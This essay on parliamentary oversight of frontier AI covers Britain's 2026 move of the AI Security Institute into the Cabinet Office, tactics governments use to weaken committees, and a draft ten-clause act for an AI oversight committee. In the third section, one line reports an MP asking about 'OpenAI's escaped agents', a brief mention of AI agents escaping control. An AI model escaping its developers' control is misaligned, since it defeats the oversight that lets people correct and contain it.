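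A prime minister can reorganise government departments without a vote. In 2007 the Commons Public Administration Committee asked for timely public scrutiny of such reorganisations and some parliamentary control over them, but the government refused.

The Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?* explains that the House of Commons must vote to amend its standing orders to create, abolish or rename a committee or change its remit. The government normally proposes the motion, and although MPs can amend it, the government decides the outcome in practice. There is no deadline for making these changes. The rules entitle each department to a committee, but the House can keep others as well.

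The Commons could therefore have abolished Onwurah's committee, but it kept the committee and narrowed its official remit. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), MPs were due on 14 September to turn it into the Science and Technology Committee, officially covering only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The committee was using its new name by October.

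There is no good reason to read the cut to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's remit as punishment for Onwurah's letter to the AI minister on 4 September. MPs were due to make the cut ten days after the letter, but it followed from a reorganisation announced in July, and the committee had had the same narrow remit before the science department existed. In the letter, Onwurah asked about OpenAI's escaped agents, and her committee challenged the government over Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Clifford chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and planned to stay in that post while taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

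The government's reasons for the reorganisation were also ordinary. The Cabinet Office said that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belonged in the departments where they could have the most direct effect. It wanted AI strategy and adoption across the civil service to be handled at the centre of government. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports that two industry groups, Startup Coalition and TechUK, had warned before the announcement that the reorganisation was "the wrong change at the wrong time" and would slow the institute's work.

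Onwurah objected more to the disruption than to the effect on her own committee. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* says she cited her committee's finding that a July 2024 reshuffle had delayed the government's digital plans. The committee had also said the digital team should have been in the Cabinet Office all along, so she was not against moving work to the centre in principle. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) says she wrote to ministers for details in August because the press had reported where teams would go but ministers had not confirmed it.

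Three ministers replied by letter on 8 September. More than seven weeks after the technology ministry was broken up, the government had still not settled where some of its functions would go, and the business department would keep part of AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure (letter summarised in MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*, 2026). A week later, the science committee held a hearing on the changes. Witnesses included the president of the Royal Society and an executive director of the Institute for Government.

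### Who now watches the institute

On paper, scrutiny of the institute now seems to fall to a committee with an opposition chair. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee usually examines the Cabinet Office, and its chair, Simon Hoare, is a Conservative, as Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026) records. The institute previously came under a committee with a governing-party chair, so the move does not look like an attempt by ministers to shield it from their opponents.

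The committee's claim is less firm than Onwurah's was. Beyond the Vote's *Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee* lists its remit as constitutional issues, the reports of an ombudsman who handles complaints about public services, and "the quality and standards of administration" in civil service departments. The remit does not name the Cabinet Office, but in practice the committee treats the department as part of it. The committee's *The work of the Cabinet Office* (2026) is the transcript of a session in June, before the institute moved, in which it questioned the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo.

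Hoare's remit over administration is well suited to asking whether ministers had delayed a test result, how the institute recruits its staff, or whether the team promoting AI inside government has any say over the team testing it. It gives him a weaker basis for asking whether a particular model was safe. His committee also has plenty of other work, and it does not appear to have examined the institute since the move.

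Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance the day after the institute's director gave evidence in October, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, are Labour MPs. Its remit, printed in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), mentions only the business department and its associated public bodies, which excludes the institute. But the AI minister holds a post in both that department and the institute's, and nobody objected to the inquiry because the subject was too important.

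A Conservative chair has the stronger formal claim to oversee the institute, but a Labour chair has done so in practice. This is untidy but not obviously worse than the previous arrangement, since British committees have always strayed outside their remits. Onwurah's committee began its long inquiry into the governance of AI in 2022, when its remit covered only the Government Office for Science, as it does now. In late October 2026 the renamed Science and Technology Committee was preparing to question ministers from the culture, health and education departments.

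The drawback of the change is that no single committee is clearly responsible for frontier AI. A minister who does not want to answer Byrne can say that the institute is a matter for Hoare's committee, and Hoare's members may assume that Byrne is dealing with it. Three committees with overlapping interests could also call the same developer to three hearings in one autumn and then to none for a year.

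The opposition's gain is also accidental, because no rule reserves the public administration chair for a non-governing member. The parties allotted it to the Conservatives after the 2024 election, but Conservatives had also chaired the committee while their party was in government. The institute could again come under a governing-party chair after another reorganisation, or if the Conservatives return to government and keep the chair.

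### A chair the Prime Minister did not choose

In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government tried and failed to steer the choice of chair for Britain's intelligence committee. Five of the nine members who elect the chair were Conservatives, and the government expected them to choose Chris Grayling, a former transport secretary with little background in intelligence.

Another Conservative, Julian Lewis, stood against him. Lewis had chaired the Defence Committee and previously served on the intelligence committee. Lewis won by five votes to four, with his own vote and those of the four opposition members. The government expelled him from the Conservative parliamentary party the same day, saying that he had worked with Labour for his own advantage. It readmitted him at the end of the year, and he remained chair throughout.

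Lewis was at least as qualified as Grayling to handle secrets, though a government may fairly want someone it trusts to do so, and Johnson had lawfully nominated every member of the committee. Within a week the committee published the Russia report that Johnson had held back.

The government failed because Lewis, a member of its own party, was willing to defy it, and because it could not remove him once he had won. He lost standing among his colleagues when he was expelled from the party, but he kept the chair. He still supported the government in most respects, so the case also shows that a chair's independence can come from the election rather than from party affiliation.

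The Cabinet Office also had influence over the committee through its staff, who belonged to the department even though the committee oversaw it. Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, told the Commons in February 2026 that the committee under him had been particularly concerned about the department's dominant role in its affairs. The Cabinet Office now houses the AI Security Institute as well. Staff of the Commons committees that might examine the institute work for the House, so ministers do not have the same control over those committees.

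### Votes and visibility

Most of these methods need only the majority the government already has, and some need no vote. They differ more in how easily the public can notice them.

| Method | Case | Votes needed | Visibility to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Fiji, 2016 | Simple majority of the chamber, if the rule is in standing orders | High: a public debate and a recorded change |
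| Drop a convention | Jamaica, 2020 | No vote on the convention; ordinary majorities when committees choose chairs | Moderate: clear once the new chairs are known |
| Refuse or remove a chair | Germany, 2019–2025 | Majority of the committee | High, although individual votes may be secret |
| Add government members | Canada, 2026 | Simple majority of the chamber | High on the day; later defeats in committee attract little notice |
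| Restrict the agenda | Nova Scotia, 2018 | Majority of the committee | Low: hearings that never happen are hard to report |
| Install a nominal opponent | West Bengal, 2021 | None, if the Speaker appoints | High when the defection is public, low when loyalty is private |
| Reject the chair's report | India, 2011 | Majority of the committee | High if the draft leaks, otherwise low |
| Create a second committee | Punjab, 2019 | Usually a simple majority of the chamber | Low: it can look like extra scrutiny |
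| Reorganise ministries and remits | Britain, 2026 | None to move a body; simple majority to change a committee's remit | High for the ministries, low for the remits |
| Steer the committee's choice of chair | Britain, 2020 (failed) | Majority of the committee | Low if it succeeds without a contest |

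## Design features that make oversight last

Fiji's government used an ordinary majority to delete the rule that reserved the Public Accounts Committee chair for the opposition. A legislature can put such a rule somewhere harder to change than standing orders, but how much protection this gives depends on whether the country has any laws that an ordinary majority can't change.

### Why standing orders cannot bind the next majority

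A newly elected chamber has the same authority as the one before it. Standing orders are decisions of the chamber, so a new majority can reverse them, including any order that requires a two-thirds vote for its own repeal. The US House of Representatives adopts its rules again at the start of each two-year term. Only a higher law, usually a constitution, can hold the chamber to a larger majority.

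In its 2019 checklist, *Parameters on the Relationship between the Parliamentary Majority and the Opposition*, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found that a simple majority can change parliament's rules in most countries. Austria requires a two-thirds majority, Spain requires an absolute majority (more than half of all members, not just of those voting), and France requires the Constitutional Council's approval. The Commission suggests that changes could also take effect after a delay, so that the majority making them does not benefit at once.

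The commission would entrench only the most fundamental rules. Sweden has a good model for separating these from the details. Its Riksdag Act, which governs the work of parliament, ranks between the constitution and ordinary law. According to Legislationline, an online library of legislation, the Riksdag can change the Act's main provisions either by passing the same change twice with a general election in between, or by passing it once with the support of three-quarters of those voting and more than half of all members. It can change the supplementary provisions in the same way as any other law.

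Sweden may soon make the slower route harder. The Riksdag's *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts* describes a proposal to require the support of two-thirds of all members at the vote after the election. The proposal has passed once and, according to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, needs a second vote in the parliament elected in 2026. The existing rules do not require two-thirds for that vote, so a narrow majority could impose the higher threshold on later parliaments.

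Britain has no written constitution above Parliament, so it cannot entrench a committee in this way. An Act would still give a committee more protection and power than a standing order. Repealing it would take another bill, which needs several votes in both Houses, and the Lords can delay most bills by about a year. An Act can also require people outside Parliament to cooperate, for example by making developers hand over test logs, and courts can enforce those duties.

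A later Parliament can repeal an Act by simple majority, even if the Act requires a larger one. In October 2019, British law required the votes of two-thirds of all MPs to call an early election. Boris Johnson's government tried to call one on 28 October and fell well short. The next day, MPs passed a short bill setting an election date, which needed only a simple majority. Parliament repealed the two-thirds rule in 2022.

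Courts might also decline to enforce a statutory rule about who chairs a Commons committee, because the Bill of Rights stops them from questioning proceedings in Parliament. The Venice Commission is concerned that statutes give outsiders such as presidents and constitutional courts a say in a parliament's internal affairs. It prefers rules of procedure that only a qualified majority can change, but Westminster has no way to entrench such a requirement.

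### Defining the subject and the opposition

A remit tied to a ministry changes when the prime minister reorganises ministries, as happened with Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026. Tying the remit to a subject avoids this. Australia's committee on AI has a subject remit, as does the Commons Environmental Audit Committee, which examines how the whole of government affects the environment. Such remits overlap with those of departmental committees, which can still question the same ministers, and witnesses may have to give the same evidence twice.

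Oversight also needs a lasting definition of what it covers. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which AI systems need independent verification by looking at how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomously the system acts, and whether existing oversight can assess it. A committee could use the same criteria. They are vaguer than a computing-power threshold and leave more to argue about, but they should go out of date more slowly.

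Reserving a chair for the opposition requires a test of which parties count as opposition. The simplest is whether a party has a minister, which is part of the test in the Northern Ireland Assembly's 2016 Act. But this would count a party as opposition even if it keeps the government in office without joining it. The Venice Commission notes that parliaments most often look at how members behaved when the government took office or the budget passed, and ignore later votes on particular bills. But under that test, an opposition party that helps to pass a budget in an emergency could lose its claim to the chair. A written agreement to support the government is probably better evidence that a party is not in opposition, though it leaves out private understandings.

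The Venice Commission favours letting members who change sides keep their seats, but accepts that they may lose posts they hold on behalf of a political group. Under that rule, Mukul Roy could have stayed in the West Bengal assembly after joining the governing party, but not as a committee chair. The rule should apply only to a chair who joins the government's side. If leaving one's own party were enough, a party leader could remove an independent-minded chair by expelling them from the party, as the Conservatives expelled Julian Lewis.

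There may also be no opposition member to chair the committee. One party won all 15 seats in Grenada's lower house in 1999, and the house then provided for its Public Accounts Committee to include senators whom the government had not appointed. Straker, a Grenadian journalist, reports that once the house had an opposition again, its leader objected to including senators. The government's leader in the house told the standing orders committee to remove them from the rule. If that committee did so, Grenada will have no fallback the next time one party wins every seat.

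The Northern Ireland Act has a different kind of gap. It requires standing orders to dissolve the Opposition if all ministers leave office. This makes sense for a body that scrutinises ministers, but an AI oversight body would need to keep working, because developers would go on releasing models while politicians negotiated.

### Keeping a chair in post

Fixed terms and limits on removal protect a chair who annoys the majority. In Nepal's House of Representatives, committee members elect their chair by majority, but removing one takes two-thirds of the committee and a resolution that the chair has not acted honestly. Subedi (2024), in *How secure are the positions of parliamentary committee chairpersons*, reports that the post otherwise falls vacant only if the chair resigns, becomes a minister or leaves parliament.

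Nepal also expects an opposition member to chair its Public Accounts Committee, and the two rules came into conflict. In July 2021, a change of government put the Nepali Congress in power while one of its members held the chair. He did not resign, and the UML, which had just lost office and wanted the post, boycotted the committee. By March 2024, coalitions had shifted so that the UML held the chair and Congress had a claim to it, and Subedi reported that Congress might boycott the committee in turn.

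This happened because Nepal had no rule that the chair falls vacant when the holder's party enters government, not really because of the two-thirds rule. A country can have such a vacancy rule and still strongly protect the chair against dismissal.

A two-thirds threshold for removal also fails to prevent the governing party from acting alone if its majority is large enough. The Jamaica Labour Party had 49 of 63 seats in 2020, so its proportional share of an eleven-member committee would be eight or nine members, and eight votes would meet the threshold. Removal should therefore require some votes from non-governing members, as the British rule on removing select committee chairs already does in a mild form.

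### Powers that need only a minority

Germany lets a minority start an inquiry that the majority does not want. Under Article 44 of its constitution, the Basic Law, the Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members request one. According to the Bundestag's *Committees of inquiry established in accordance with Article 44*, these committees can question witnesses and experts, ask courts and authorities to investigate further, and report to the full chamber. A quarter of a committee's members can also require it to obtain particular evidence, unless the request is unlawful or the evidence cannot be obtained.

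Any quarter of the members, whatever their parties, has the right to demand an inquiry. After the 2013 election, the two parties outside the governing coalition, the Left and the Greens, held only about a fifth of the seats. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that they would have needed roughly 35 coalition members to reach a quarter. The majority let 120 members demand an inquiry during that term, but the Left wanted a secure right and went to court.

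In *No obligation under the Basic Law to create specific rights* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a bid to lower the share of members needed to use parliamentary minority rights. The judges agreed that oversight must not depend on the majority's goodwill. But they held that the framers of the Basic Law had weighed the protection of minorities against the danger of abuse when they chose the thresholds, and that a court could not lower them. They also held that rights for opposition groups alone would violate the equality of members, since MPs who support the government are supposed to scrutinise it too. A German law that reserved an AI committee's chair for the opposition might well meet the same objection, but a power open to any quarter of the members would not.

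A majority can also try to change the threshold for calling an inquiry. A bill in the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, a German state parliament, would raise the number of signatures needed from 21 of 101 members to a quarter, or 26. That would only match the federal rule, but five more signatures can determine whether a party can call an inquiry alone.

A majority can also resist a demand by declaring it invalid. In a July debate in the Austrian Parliament (2025), the governing parties argued that a minority's request for an inquiry was unlawful. The opposition Greens said they had legal doubts too but did not think the government had made its case. A minority right therefore needs someone outside the majority to settle such disputes, either a court or a parliamentary body on which the opposition is strong.

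### Staff, dissent and checkers' reports

Congress defunded the US Office of Technology Assessment without repealing its founding law, so a committee needs some protection for its budget as well as its powers. The nearest model is the cross-party commission that handles the budget of Britain's National Audit Office. Northern Ireland's Act protects funding for opposing views by requiring extra payments to opposition parties, although the parties could easily spend the money on press officers. However, a committee with guaranteed funding will get the same amount next year even if it wastes this year's.

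Technical staff need protection from the majority as well. The Venice Commission recommends that parliaments choose their head of staff by consensus or after serious consultation with every party, for a term that outlasts the current legislature. But if a committee required a two-thirds vote to appoint its chief technical adviser, either side could keep the post empty. Allowing a simple majority in a second round does not help much, because the government can just wait for that round. The commission suggests letting a neutral figure choose when politicians cannot agree. For a technical adviser, that could be the auditor general.

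A duty to publish dissent would have helped India's Public Accounts Committee in its 2011 dispute over the spectrum report. The Venice Commission lists seven European countries where minority reports are common, including Germany, Italy and Sweden. However, members who can always publish their own version have less reason to agree on a shared one. The chair should still seek agreement, but the majority should not be able to suppress a finding by refusing to agree to it.

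Committees also need to see what technical checkers find. A law could require Britain's AI Security Institute to send its reports to a committee and to ministers at the same time, so that publication no longer depended on the Prime Minister. The Venice Commission notes that some independent agencies must already report regularly to parliament.

Where access to models is voluntary, a developer that expects politicians to receive every result automatically may share less with the institute, and checkers may write more timidly. Private evaluators are even harder to cover, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of those now embedded in companies. An automatic duty would work properly only alongside a legal right of access.

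### What each feature adds

A simple model shows why these features depend on one another. For a committee to expose a false safety claim, it has to examine the claim, get access to the evidence, detect the fault and publish the finding. The chance of exposure is the product of the chances at each step:

*P*(exposed) = *P*(examined) × *P*(access) × *P*(detected) × *P*(published)

The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured any of these chances for AI claims.

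| Arrangement | Examined | Access | Detected | Published | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government chair, voluntary access | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Opposition chair, voluntary access | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Opposition chair, legal right of access | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 39% |

With these numbers, a more willing chair nearly doubles the chance of exposure but leaves 85% of false claims unexposed. Better access without the new chair would do more, raising the chance from 8% to 22%, because access started lowest and so had the most room for proportional improvement. Raising the chance of publication, already 0.9, would add little, but if a government majority learned to suppress reports and that chance dropped to 0.4, the 39% would fall to 17%.

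Multiplying is correct as long as each number is the chance of success at that step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. Comparing the rows also assumes that changing one number doesn't change the others, which may well be false. A developer facing a hostile chair might stop cooperating, and if access fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the opposition chair's 15% would fall to about 10%, hardly better than the starting point. More inquiries could also spread the same few engineers more thinly and lower the chance of detection.

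The model also counts only false claims, not true ones that a careless or partisan committee might wrongly condemn, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean a better committee.

### What entrenchment costs

Rules that protect a good chair from removal also protect a bad one. Under Nepal's rule, a lazy chair can't be removed, because laziness is not dishonesty. Adding laziness to the grounds for removal would be a mistake, since a majority could accuse almost anyone of it. It is better to make the committee less dependent on its chair. If three other members can start an inquiry and demand documents, an idle chair can't prevent the committee from working, and the next election ends the appointment anyway. The grounds for removal should, however, cover leaking secrets and bullying staff.

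AI also changes faster than constitutions do. Under Sweden's slower procedure, a committee might wait up to four years for an election before it could correct a definition, and developers can release many models in that time. The law should therefore entrench very little. It can entrench the rules on who may chair the committee and how many members can start an inquiry, because these shouldn't depend on how AI develops. The definition of a frontier model will probably need revising, so it belongs in the supplementary provisions. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this. It sets a threshold of computing power above which stricter duties apply and lets the European Commission update it. However, drafters may guess wrong about which parts will need to change.

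Minorities can use their powers to obstruct. The Venice Commission warns that an unlimited right to create inquiries could paralyse a parliament, and it calls a threshold of one quarter rather low for most political systems. A frontier AI developer could also seek a commercial advantage by encouraging friendly members to start an inquiry into a rival and demand documents that tie up the rival's engineers for months.

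Rationing inquiries would prevent most abuse of them. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments, would give each group an inquiry on a subject of its choice at set intervals, which makes the group think about what it most wants to know. Requests for documents should be specific, and members should declare contacts with rival companies. Some abuse would remain, but it seems reasonable to accept a few unnecessary inquiries, because each wastes a few months, while missing a false claim about biological weapons could do far more harm.

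### A draft for a frontier AI committee

The clauses below are written for an Act in a parliament like Britain's, with a committee of eleven.

1. The committee examines the safety of frontier AI, developers' safety claims, and what any public body does about either, whichever minister is responsible.
2. Governing parties hold at most six of the eleven seats. A party is governing if it has a minister or has agreed in writing to keep the government in office.
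3. All MPs elect the chair by secret ballot from those outside the governing parties. If nobody eligible will serve, the chair goes to a member of the second chamber who sits with no party.
4. The chair serves until the next general election, but loses the post on joining a governing party or if the chair's own party becomes one. Otherwise, removal needs eight votes, including at least three from non-governing members, and proof of serious misconduct or long absence.
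5. Any three members can start an inquiry, and no member can sign for more than two a year. In an inquiry, any three can require a developer or public body to produce specified documents within 21 days. A judge settles any dispute within another 21 days, and the committee keeps sensitive material secure.
6. Any body that tests frontier models with public money sends its full report to the committee on the day ministers receive it, and no later than 30 days after testing ends. Every three months it also lists the tests that it started, abandoned or could not run, with reasons.
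7. The committee hires its own technical staff on five-year contracts. Only a vote of the whole House can cut its budget below last year's, after inflation.
8. The committee publishes its reports with any dissent attached. If the majority rejects the chair's draft, the committee publishes the draft and the votes. It may withhold only trade secrets and details that could help someone cause serious harm, and the auditor general decides disputed cases.
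9. Eight members together can update the definition of frontier AI and the deadlines.
10. A change to any other clause takes effect after the next general election.

### How a government might get round it

Suppose the tax authority has bought a developer's model and the minister has told Parliament that it is safe. Three committee members doubt this. The government has a comfortable majority and would prefer that nobody investigate.

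Reorganising ministries does not take AI safety out of the committee's remit, which is defined by subject. If the governing party recruits the chair, the post becomes vacant. Clause 3 does not stop government MPs from voting for the mildest opposition candidate, but their choice matters less than it would elsewhere because the three members who have doubts can begin an inquiry without the chair. The government's six members could also start soft inquiries of their own, so clause 5 applies the yearly limit to each member. Under a committee-wide limit, those six could use up the whole allowance by February.

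The developer might then refuse to hand over its logs. Even with a dispute, the process should take 42 days, less than the usual gap between a leading developer's releases. An order would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the country, unless Parliament also made compliance a condition of doing business there.

A minister trying to avoid oversight would focus on clause 6. The committee has a right to reports, so the minister would prevent them from being written by asking the institute to test something else first or to give its findings orally. The quarterly list would show tests the institute had abandoned, but not tests nobody had proposed. The committee's staff could still request the developer's test results and look for gaps, but they would struggle to repeat the institute's work. The government could also make it harder to recruit these staff, without cutting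 the budget, by holding their pay at civil service rates.

If the inquiry finds against the model, the six can vote down the report, but they can't stop the draft from appearing. The government's remaining option is to repeal the Act. Clause 10 wouldn't prevent this, because the same bill can repeal that clause too, and a government with a majority in the Commons can eventually overcome the Lords. Repeal would take months, and ministers would have to explain in public why they were abolishing a committee that had just criticised a model they had bought. Some governments would find that too embarrassing, but one with loyal MPs and voters who cared about other things could go ahead.

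The minister could also leave the committee alone and keep using the model. None of the ten clauses gives the committee power over that decision.
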